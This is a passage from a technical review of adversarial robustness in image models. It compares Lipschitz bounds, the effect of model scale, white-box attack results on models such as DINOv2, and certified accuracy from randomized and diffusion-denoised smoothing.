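| Parameters | Minimum L, Bubeck and Sellke | Minimum L, Wu and colleagues | Maximum average input margin, von Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 1 | 0.036 |
| 1 million | 7 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 47 million | 1 | 0.036 | 1 |

Von Berg and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified almost every training example correctly. They estimated each input margin by attacking the image at increasing radii until the prediction changed, which gives an upper limit on the margin. On CIFAR-10, the average input margin grew with width and then levelled off, as did the ratio of output margin to estimated L. They suggest that the plateau appears as the networks approach the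 best classifier of their type, which on CIFAR-10 was only about 50% accurate. Whether size is sufficient for robustness under suitable training remains open. They cite work by Bombari and colleagues, who proved that it is sufficient for one idealised kind of regression but not for another.

A low Lipschitz constant on the training data does not guarantee low error under attack on new data. A network that has fitted noise must do worse on new data than on its training set, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gap persists under attacks of radius ρ as long as Lρ is small enough. The paper's general lower bound on L is still of order n^(1/d), while its bound for functions with low error under attack also depends on ρ. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so these results give no further reason to expect larger models to be more robust.

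### How training changes the slope

Khromov and Singh (2023) computed lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of ordinary networks in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. The lower bound is the steepest slope at any training input, and the upper bound is the product of the layer bounds.

Both the lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose during training. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 units, trained on a small synthetic version of MNIST, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With hidden layers of 65,536 units, the increases were smaller, at 40-fold and 10-fold. The bounds also rose with squared error, which does not always reward larger outputs as cross-entropy does, so that reward does not seem to fully explain the rise.

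For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper bound was around 10²⁷ before training began. The true Lipschitz constant seems to be much closer to the lower bound. In a two-dimensional example, where Khromov and Singh could sample the whole input space densely, the lower bound was 136, the steepest slope they found was 144, and the upper bound was 389. When they blended the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a ResNet18 was steepest, the slopes at the blends were less than twice as large as those at the original images.

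### The peak at the interpolation threshold

As networks get wider, their test error often falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The threshold is the size at which a network can just fit all its training data. When Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, both Lipschitz bounds also rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it.

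Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found this independently in convolutional networks and ResNets, using the average slope at the training images and the product of the layer bounds. The average slope also peaked in vision transformers. They randomised up to 20% of the labels. They trained without weight decay or batch normalisation, so the fall beyond the threshold came from plain training and greater width. This is the best evidence from measured Lipschitz constants that size by itself makes networks smoother.

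Gamba and colleagues link the effect to the way a layer combines weights and inputs. Let W be the first layer's weights, x the input, and u the gradient of an output with respect to the product Wx. The gradient with respect to the weights then has size ‖u‖‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to the input has size at most ‖W‖‖u‖. Therefore

slope in the input ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) × slope in the weights.

If training ends at a point where small changes to the weights hardly affect the output, small changes to the input also hardly affect the output, provided that ‖W‖ is moderate. The curvature of the loss, which measures sensitivity to the weights, also peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell. The argument linking weight sensitivity to input sensitivity covers only the training inputs, so an attacker may find nearby inputs where the output changes more sharply.

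The fall in Lipschitz constants beyond the threshold agrees with the law of robustness. The rise before it does not contradict the law, because the law applies only once a network has fitted some noise. Enlarging a network that cannot yet fit its data may therefore make it steeper. Label noise moves the threshold to larger model sizes. As Khromov and Singh shuffled more of the CIFAR-10 labels, networks became steeper while they could still fit the labels and smoother once they could not. The widest networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

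### Why a certificate needs the upper bound

Khromov and Singh consider the lower bound the better guide to how a network behaves, and their measurements support this. But a certificate requires the upper bound, because the network could be steeper between the sampled points.

The upper bound on the untrained ResNet50's Lipschitz constant is 10²⁷, so the certified radius would be negligible even if greater width made the bound a million times smaller. An upper bound on the slope within ε of one image would be enough to certify that image, and could be far smaller than the global bound. Formal verifiers can compute such local bounds for small networks, but the computation required grows quickly with size, so scaling up a network can make its smoothness harder to prove even if it makes the network smoother.

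### Two networks with the same accuracy

Two networks can be equally accurate and still have very different provable Lipschitz bounds. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two three-layer ReLU networks that each classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, had a bound of 7,618.8. The other was trained with Muon and a spectral cap, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, and had a bound of 15.2.

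These bounds use the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so multiplying a bound by √(10/3,072), or 0.057, converts it to ℓ2. The last column gives the certified radius, 1/(√2 L), for an output margin of 1.

| Training | Bound in the RMS norm | Bound in ℓ2 | Certified ℓ2 radius |
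|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW with weight decay | 7,618.8 | 435 | 0.0016 |
| Muon with a spectral cap | 15.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Newhouse and colleagues do not state how they scaled the pixels. If the values ran from 0 to 1, the first radius is less than half of a 1/255 step in a single colour value, while the second is well above the largest radius commonly used for Lipschitz certificates on CIFAR-10. If they standardised the images by dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.25, both radii shrink to about a quarter in the original pixel units, but the ratio between them remains about 500.

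The networks' real output margins probably differ, which would narrow the gap. The capped network gave the correct class a lower average probability on clean images, which suggests smaller margins. But the AdamW network would need margins about 500 times larger to match its certificates. The capped network also kept more of its accuracy as the ℓ2 radius grew in an attack on 2,000 test images, so its lower bound reflects a difference in behaviour, not only a tighter calculation.

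The spectral cap is a targeted defence because it enforces a limit on steepness. Muon with ordinary weight decay has nearly the same effect. Each Muon step can raise the norm of a weight matrix by at most the learning rate η, while weight decay of strength λ multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη. At a norm of 1/λ, the decay removes η, which cancels the largest possible step, so the norm can never grow past 1/λ. AdamW has no such bound, because the norm of its steps has no fixed limit.

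With λ = 0.1, three layers have a combined Lipschitz constant of at most 10³ in the RMS norm, or 57 in ℓ2. An output margin of 1 then gives a certified radius of at least 0.012, so ordinary training does produce a certificate, though a small one. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since the RMS bound for 50 plain layers would be 10⁵⁰.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues also enforced Lipschitz bounds on transformers with 145 million parameters. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so they changed its scaling, removed layer normalisation and weakened the skip connections. They then capped the weights at different levels and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

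| Cap on each layer | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, standard architecture | None | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The model that matched the standard model's accuracy had a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be of practical use. The bound is probably very loose, since the model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. As with ResNet50, the network may be much smoother than anyone can prove.

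Engineers might still adopt such caps for reasons unrelated to attacks. The capped transformers trained stably without layer normalisation, while the same architecture without caps diverged. On CIFAR-10 and a small Shakespeare data set, the networks with the lowest loss had enforced bounds. If caps became a standard way to stabilise training, tighter certificates would be a by-product. However, at 145 million parameters, the caps that preserved accuracy were far too loose to certify anything.

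### Scaling under a constraint

*LipNeXt* (2026) describes an image classifier whose design avoids loose bounds. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, and a correction once per epoch removes accumulated rounding errors. The designers proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign, so they replaced convolutions with shifts. They left out attention because its slope is hard to control. The activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, which cannot increase distances either.

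Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of the layer bounds is at most 1 at any depth. An output margin of √2 therefore certifies a radius of 1, and a margin of 0.2 certifies 36/255. The training loss directly rewards such margins.

| Parameters and training data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
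| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, quadrupling the number of parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. *LipNeXt* attributes this to overfitting on a small data set. Adding images from a generative model helped the 256-million-parameter network much more than quadrupling its size had. So even with the constraint in place, extra parameters need enough data to improve certified accuracy at larger radii.

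Scale helped more on ImageNet. On a subset of 400 classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times wider and the network grew from roughly 64 million parameters to a billion. Adding depth helped only up to 64 layers. On all 1,000 classes, the designers trained separate networks for each radius. As the parameter count rose from one billion to two billion, certified accuracy rose from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255 and from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1. An earlier Lipschitz-constrained network with 51 million parameters had reached 35.0% and 14.2% at those radii.

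The constraint still lowers accuracy considerably. The two-billion-parameter network trained for radius 36/255 classified 57.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and the one trained for radius 1 classified 41.0% correctly. An ordinary ResNet50, with about 25 million parameters, reaches about 76%. At radius 1, the certified accuracy of 22.4% is also well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing, though smoothing requires far more computation.

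## Large vision models under noise and attack

Engineers have scaled image models far beyond the sizes in most of these experiments, mainly to make them more accurate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 such models, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images and sizes of 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Some models had learned from labelled images, some from images paired with captions, and some from images alone.

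The researchers changed test images in six ways and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it. The table shows three of the models. SigLIP2 was trained on captioned web images, and DINOv2 was trained on a smaller, carefully selected set of images without labels or captions.

| | ResNet50 | SigLIP2-SO400 | DINOv2-G |
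|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.2 million | 22 billion | 142 million |
| Parameters | 26 million | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness | 7.4% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Overlaid circles | 80.4% | 35.9% | 13.4% |
| Overlaid polygons | 81.9% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| Objects pasted onto new backgrounds | 19.7% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Noise, blur, weather and digital corruption (ImageNet-C) | 39.3% | 16.7% | 9.6% |
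| Paintings, sketches and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 56.5% | 4.0% | 17.9% |
| Mean of the six | 47.5% | 15.6% | 10.3% |

For the last two categories, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the rate from the overall fall in accuracy. Where they could check, the estimates were about 3 points too low on average but ranked the models consistently.

### Data, size and curation

Across the 36 models, the mean success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. Over the whole range, from 1.2 million images to 22 billion, the fitted line falls by only about 13 points, from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the rate by 13.4 points.

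Larger models tend to be trained on more data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the slope for parameters hardly changed, at 12.5 points, but the slope for data shrank to 0.46. In that fit, the entire range of data accounts for a difference of about 2 points.

The slope for parameters also holds when the data stay fixed. All four DINOv2 models used the same 142 million images, and their success rates fell from 32.6% at 23 million parameters to 10.3% at 1.1 billion, or about 13 points per tenfold increase. The effect of data is less certain. For one CLIP model, which learns by matching images to captions, going from 400 million images to 2.5 billion lowered the rate from 27.1% to 24.3%, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase. This is much closer to the simple slope than to the joint one. But another CLIP model of the same size, trained on 2 billion images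 from two sources, reached 18.5%, so the choice of images and the training recipe can matter more than the number of images.

Other comparisons support this. DINOv2-G did better than SigLIP2-SO400, which has almost as many parameters and was trained on about 155 times as much data. A small CLIP model trained on 2 billion images had a rate of 40.2%, hardly better than the 40.8% of a model with the same patch size trained on 14 million labelled images. Zimmerli and colleagues blame the low quality of captions and images from the web. The test may also have put CLIP at a disadvantage, because CLIP had to classify ImageNet pictures from the class names alone, without training on ImageNet labels. PaliGemma, which had the most data and the most parameters, scored only 32.0%, though most of its parameters are in its language model.

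Data helped most with paintings and sketches, probably because web collections already contain many of them. SigLIP2-SO400 was far better than DINOv2-G in this category and worse in the other five. Such a gain comes from training on similar pictures and need not make the model more stable in general. Corruption results are also still improving. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, the successor to DINOv2, was the most robust to ImageNet-C of those compared.

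Three epochs of targeted fine-tuning let a ResNet50 match a much larger model on masked images. Zimmerli and colleagues added a faint polygon mask to half of the training images, then tested the model on ten easy classes under a denser and more opaque mask. Its accuracy was 87%, the same as that of a DINOv2 model more than three times its size, compared with 26% for the ordinary ResNet50 and 93% for people. The defence worked less well on masks in colours the model had not been trained on.

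### Perturbations chosen without the model

The attacker applies the same circles to every image without looking at the model's weights or answers. An attacker who can use the model's gradient needs a far smaller change.

Suppose the output margin m falls at a constant rate s in the steepest direction away from an image. An attacker who moves in that direction reaches the decision boundary at distance m/s. A perturbation of length r in a random direction typically changes the margin by only rs/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d = 150,528 and √d is about 388.

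If m = 10 and s = 20, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.5 to cause an error. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is almost 200 times longer, at about 97, yet it typically moves the margin by only 5. The margin becomes negative only when the noise lowers it by more than 10, or two standard deviations, so the model still classifies 97.7% of noisy copies correctly.

The masks can also change pixels far more than attacks in a small norm ball. At half opacity, a mask can move a pixel value by up to 128 steps out of 255, while norm-ball attacks usually allow fewer than ten. The mask results therefore give little evidence about small perturbations. A model that fails on such an obvious change may still withstand faint ones, and success shows stability only at one distant point, not at the vast number of untested points inside the ball. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based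 attacks to future work.

### White-box attacks on ordinary models

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) ran such attacks on DINOv2, with access to its weights and a limit of 3/255 on the change to each colour value. Fifty steps of PGD reduced the smallest model's accuracy on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, from 94.89% to 0.00%. The same model's accuracy was 94.63% after JPEG compression and 94.36% in greyscale. *Beyond Classification* (2025) had already found this contrast in DINOv2 between ordinary distortions and attacks.

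They also attacked three sizes of DINOv2 on image retrieval, in which the model finds other photographs of the same building. The attack pushed the features of each query image away from their original values. The table shows the results alongside the mean success rates from Zimmerli and colleagues. Retrieval scores run from 0 to 100.

| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Success of the six fixed changes | Retrieval, clean | Retrieval under PGD at 3/255 |
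|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 million | 32.6% | 84.46 | 0.46 |
| Base | 86 million | 22.1% | 88.17 | 0.46 |
| Large | 300 million | 12.6% | 88.91 | 0.46 |

As the models grew, the fixed changes succeeded less than half as often, but the score under PGD was 0.46 every time. Every score was also below 1.6 under two stronger attacks.

An attack this successful could hide a difference between the models. If the large one withstood perturbations of 0.5/255 and the small one only 0.2/255, both would still fail at 3/255. The attacks rule out useful ℓ∞ certificates at 3/255 for the undefended models, but not ℓ2 certificates at 0.5, because changing every colour value by 3/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 4.6, which is beyond the usual radii for smoothing on ImageNet.

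Smaller perturbations also work on some models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that Schlarmann and Hein (2023) could fully control the captions produced by OpenFlamingo, a model that describes images, with pixel changes of 1/255. At 224 by 224 pixels, that is an ℓ2 length of at most 1.5. The paper also describes a study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2024), in which neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model made such systems more robust.

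The experiments by Fox and colleagues seem more encouraging. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a language model with a CLIP image encoder, answered 87.4% of questions about images correctly. Under PGD, its accuracy was 80.4% at 2/255 and 76.8% at 16/255, but the attack took only five steps at the smallest radius. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision, the other model they tested, rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. A thorough attack would be at least as effective at the larger radius, because every perturbation allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed there. Sampling error may explain part of the rise, since each test used 500 questions, but a weak attack is the more likely cause.

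Attacks on other systems built from these encoders mostly succeed:

- PaliGemma uses a SigLIP encoder. When Belousov and colleagues attacked the encoder at 3/255, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 77.1% to 32.7%.
- OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm, uses DINOv2 and SigLIP together. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites an experiment in which PGD at 16/255 cut its success rate from over 95% to under 5%.
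- A detector of fake images built on DINOv2 held out better. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), even white-box PGD never succeeded on more than 62% of images, which the paper attributes to the stability of DINOv2's features.

The detector is evidence that the task and the layers added on top of DINOv2 can make an attack harder. It is weak evidence that DINOv2's features are stable in the worst case, because other white-box attacks moved those features far enough to ruin classification and retrieval. Larger models are not reliably more robust either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three sizes of DINOv2 with the same defence, and the smallest was the most robust to PGD at 8/255.

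### Accuracy under Gaussian noise

A network that every white-box attack can fool can still support a smoothing certificate, because adversarial examples may lie in small misclassified regions that most noisy copies of the image fall outside. Accuracy under Gaussian noise is therefore the one average-case measure that contributes directly to a worst-case guarantee.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained models, without a denoiser, on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. The table shows four sizes of vision transformer trained with the same recipe, AugReg. The last column gives the smoothing radius, in multiples of the noise level σ, calculated as if every image had the average accuracy.

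| Vision transformer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Share of accuracy lost | Radius if every image were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5% | 40.3% | 47% | None |
| Small | 81.4% | 62.4% | 23% | 0.32σ |
| Base | 84.5% | 71.2% | 16% | 0.56σ |
| Large | 85.8% | 76.6% | 11% | 0.73σ |

Scale improves accuracy under noise more than clean accuracy. From the small model to the large one, noisy accuracy rises by 14 points and clean accuracy by 4. More training data also helps. The base model scored only 62.2% under noise when it trained on ImageNet's thousand classes without first training on the larger ImageNet-21K.

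But 0.73σ is a modest radius. Certifying a radius of 0.5 would require the model to keep its 76.6% accuracy at a σ of about 0.69. Raising σ usually lowers accuracy, so the certificate can't be enlarged just by adding more noise.

Kim and colleagues conclude that patch size and image resolution matter more to robustness than model size. They measure robustness by how far a model rises in the ranking of all 1,174 models once they add noise, and transformers that cut the image into larger patches do well by that measure. But a certificate depends on accuracy under noise rather than change in rank, and the base model's accuracy under noise fell from 73.5% with 8-pixel patches to 71.2% with 16-pixel patches and 65.3% with 32-pixel patches. The models with larger patches rose in the ranking because their clean accuracy was lower.

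Their theory also shows how a design can resist noise without resisting attacks. Averaging a 16 by 16 patch of pixels reduces independent noise 16-fold, because most of it cancels. But if an ℓ∞ attacker shifts all 256 pixels in the same direction, averaging does not reduce the shift.

Preprocessing affects robustness to both noise and attack. Before an image enters a network, software divides its colour values by a fixed standard deviation. CLIP models use smaller divisors than many other vision transformers, which further magnifies any change to the pixels. Kim and colleagues calculate that this can raise the Lipschitz bound, measured in pixels, by a factor of up to 1.91, and a Lipschitz certificate would shrink by the same factor. They consider the smaller divisors the main reason CLIP transformers are less robust to noise than those trained on labels.

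### Why mean accuracy is not enough

The smoothing theorem needs a separate probability for each image. Accuracy on a noisy test set is the average of these probabilities, and very different sets of probabilities can have the same average.

Suppose a model classifies noisy images correctly 76.6% of the time on average. If every image had a probability of exactly 0.766 of being classified correctly, smoothing would certify all of them at radius 0.73σ and none at any larger radius. If the model instead always classified 76.6% of the images correctly under noise and always failed on the rest, smoothing could certify that 76.6% out to the sampling limit of about 3.8σ and none of the rest.

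The average does set limits on certified accuracy. Let a be the average, and let q = Φ(r/σ) be the probability an image needs for a certificate at radius r. Each certified image adds at least q to the average, so the certified share c cannot exceed a/q. Certified images add at most 1 each and the others at most q, so a ≤ c + (1 − c)q. Together these give

(a − q)/(1 − q) ≤ c ≤ a/q,

with c also between 0 and 1. For the large transformer, the limits are as follows, leaving sampling error aside.

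| Radius | Probability needed | Lowest possible certified accuracy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.50 | 53% | 100% |
| 0.5σ | 0.69 | 24% | 100% |
| σ | 0.84 | 0% | 91% |
| 2σ | 0.98 | 0% | 78% |

At a radius of σ or more, the noisy accuracy does not guarantee a certificate for even one image. Narrowing the range would require running the procedure of Cohen and colleagues on these models and counting the votes for each image. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) found that smoothing ordinary classifiers directly gave very loose certificates, and added a denoiser instead. Larger transformers should do better than those classifiers, but their average accuracy does not determine by how much.

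### How much scale contributes

Scale does improve the average of the probabilities that smoothing depends on. Between the small and large transformers, accuracy on noisy images rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters, close to the 13 points that Zimmerli and colleagues found for their fixed changes. The small transformer must have classified most noisy copies correctly for at least 25% of images, and the large one for at least 53%. If every image had the average probability, the certified radius would have grown from 0.32σ to 0.73σ.

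The input margin shows no comparable gain. This margin sets the largest radius that can be certified for the network itself, without a vote over noisy copies of the input. In DINOv2, a 14-fold increase in parameters made no visible difference to the success of a white-box attack at radius 3/255, though tests at smaller radii might reveal one.

A defence can also work better on larger models. Belousov and colleagues tried dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With three levels, DINOv2's retrieval score under their strongest attack was 72.0 for the small model, 82.8 for the base model and 88.9 for the large one. The large model's score almost equalled its clean score without dithering, though the attack did not take the dithering into account. On clean images, dithering lowered the small model's score by 7 points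 and the large model's by almost nothing.

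## Certificates from an off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier

Larger image models classify noisy pictures better, but most are still not accurate enough under noise for smoothing to work well. Denoised smoothing removes noise from each noisy copy of a picture before classifying it, so an ordinarily trained classifier can be used unchanged. Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Denoised Smoothing*, where they first tested standard classifiers without a denoiser. When they smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 directly, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and zero at 1.0. Even with no attack, the vote over noisy copies picked the right class for only 12% of pictures. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-110 smoothed the same way did no better than guessing.

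The same weakness appears with other kinds of noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for three smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5. Classifiers trained only on clean images had certified accuracies of 10% to 13%, while those trained on noisy images reached 56% to 70%.

Salman and colleagues then trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. The obvious training loss is the squared difference between the denoised picture and the original. They got better certificates by also training the denoiser to preserve the label that the classifier gave the original, although the pictures then had strange artefacts. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 4% to 33% at radius 0.5, and from zero to 14% at 1.0. When they trained the denoiser against other classifiers, without using the internals of the one being certified,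 certified accuracy at 0.5 was still 31%. They could therefore put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services without seeing the models.

The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise well; it does not have to find or remove the attacker's perturbation. The smoothing theorem holds for any function, so we can treat the denoiser and classifier as a single function f, and the certificate covers attacks on either part. But Salman and colleagues trained their denoiser for this defence, and it still certified fewer pictures than the noise-trained classifiers of Cohen and colleagues.

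### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove Gaussian noise as part of their ordinary training. Each training step mixes a clean image x with noise z to give

√α x + √(1 − α) z,

and the network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. The number α depends on a timestep. It is close to 1 at the first timestep, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last, where almost nothing but noise remains. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards through the timesteps.

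Carlini and colleagues used such a model as the denoiser without changing it. Smoothing produces noisy copies of the form x + σz, so they first had to match σ to a timestep. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α gives √α x + √α σz. This has the form the model was trained on if √α σ = √(1 − α), or

σ² = (1 − α)/α.

Solving for α gives α = 1/(1 + σ²).

Suppose σ = 0.25 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The diffusion model uses values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so the same noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on its scale. Then α = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The procedure multiplies the noisy copy by √0.8, or 0.894, and runs the model at the timestep where α is 0.8. In a common schedule, where α follows a squared cosine, that timestep is a little under 30% of the way from clean image to pure noise.

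The model estimates the clean image in one step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The procedure repeats this with fresh noise, 10,000 times for an ImageNet image and 100,000 times for a CIFAR-10 image, then applies the certificate of Cohen and colleagues to the votes. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the leading class must win about 9,820 of 10,000 votes. This is slightly more than the theorem's 97.7% because the procedure allows for sampling error.

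### One denoising step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better when a diffusion model denoised the image in one step, although many small steps make more realistic pictures. In the standard many-step process, the model repeatedly estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards it and adds a little fresh noise. Each addition destroys some information about the original picture, which the model replaces with plausible invented detail. The final image is sharp but may show a different object. One step gives a blurry average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and this is usually closer to the original. It also takes one run of the network instead of hundreds.

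The fresh noise seems to reduce accuracy more than the number of steps does. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, and a vision transformer's from 50.8% to 54.0%. They did not compute certificates for this sampler. Doing so would have taken about 35 times as many runs of the denoiser.

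Another way to use extra computation is to denoise each noisy copy several times and take a vote among the resulting labels. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy. On easy images, voting strengthens a correct label that was already ahead, but on hard ones it can strengthen a wrong label.

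### Certified accuracy

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter transformer that classifies 88.6% of clean images correctly. They tested three noise levels on 1,000 images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and its third column gives the accuracy of the vote with no attack.

| σ | α | No attack | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
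|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which for 10,000 copies is about 3.2σ, or 0.8 at the lowest noise level.

Papers usually report the best figure at each radius, which here gives 71.1% of pictures certified at 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 13.1% at 3.0. No single system achieves all three, because whoever deploys the method has to choose one σ. The system that certifies 71.1% at 0.5 certifies none at 1.0.

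The next table compares these best figures with those of other methods.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser, *Denoised Smoothing* | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Classifier trained on noise, Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best earlier classifier trained for smoothing | 57 | 45 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Off-the-shelf models, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

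At radii of 0.5 and 1.0, two networks that were not trained for robustness beat every network trained for smoothing. They roughly tied with the best of those networks at 1.5 and 2.0, and were ten points behind at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model generates content that wasn't in the original image, so the classifier receives a picture of the wrong thing.

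Part of the gap at 3.0 may come from the smaller number of samples. A radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 needs a true probability of 99.87% for the right class. With 10,000 copies, the right class can lose at most 3 votes, or 0.03%, for a picture to be certified at this radius. The earlier methods used 100,000 copies, which allows about 100 lost votes, or 0.1%.

The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. A 50-million-parameter diffusion model and a vision transformer together reached a certified accuracy of 76.7% at radius 0.25 and 32.1% at radius 1.0. At the same radii, Cohen and colleagues had reached 61% and 22%, and the best classifiers trained for smoothing had reached 74.9% and 39.8%.

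With the same denoiser, a better ordinary classifier raises these figures. The vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset than CIFAR-10. When Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell from 76.7% to 70.6%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 61.4% with a ResNet-110. Better denoisers seem to help too. Lee tried the same idea in 2021 and certified only 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the weaker diffusion models of the time. Developers improved both classifiers and denoisers for reasons unrelated to attacks, and the certificates improved as well.

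The need to fix σ in advance is a separate limit. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids it by proving that σ can differ between images, provided that it stays constant within the certified ball around each one. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies a radius within which no perturbation would change that choice. The final certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the one for the classification itself. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 17.1% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input, and the method took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The second classifier must be trained on labels produced by the certification procedure, so this improvement is a targeted defence.

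### What one certificate costs

On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and classifier used by Carlini and colleagues process 825 images per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies therefore takes about two minutes, and certifying the full test set of 10,000 images takes 14 days on one processor for each noise level.

The reported latency on ImageNet is 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. If each noisy copy takes 1.5 seconds, a certificate from 10,000 copies takes about 4.2 hours. If a whole batch of 32 takes 1.5 seconds, the certificate takes about 8 minutes. The second reading is more plausible, because under the first, the ImageNet tests would have taken more than 500 days of processor time. Either way, certifying an image takes much longer than classifying it once with BEiT, which takes a fraction of a second.

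*LipNeXt* avoids sampling, but at radius 1.0 it certifies fewer than half as many ImageNet images. Its designers consider smoothing's usual 0.1% limit on wrong certificates too high for security-critical uses, and lowering that limit takes more samples.

Several groups have tried to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster. The cluster-based classifier of Emmanouilidis and colleagues runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines on ImageNet but certifies fewer images.

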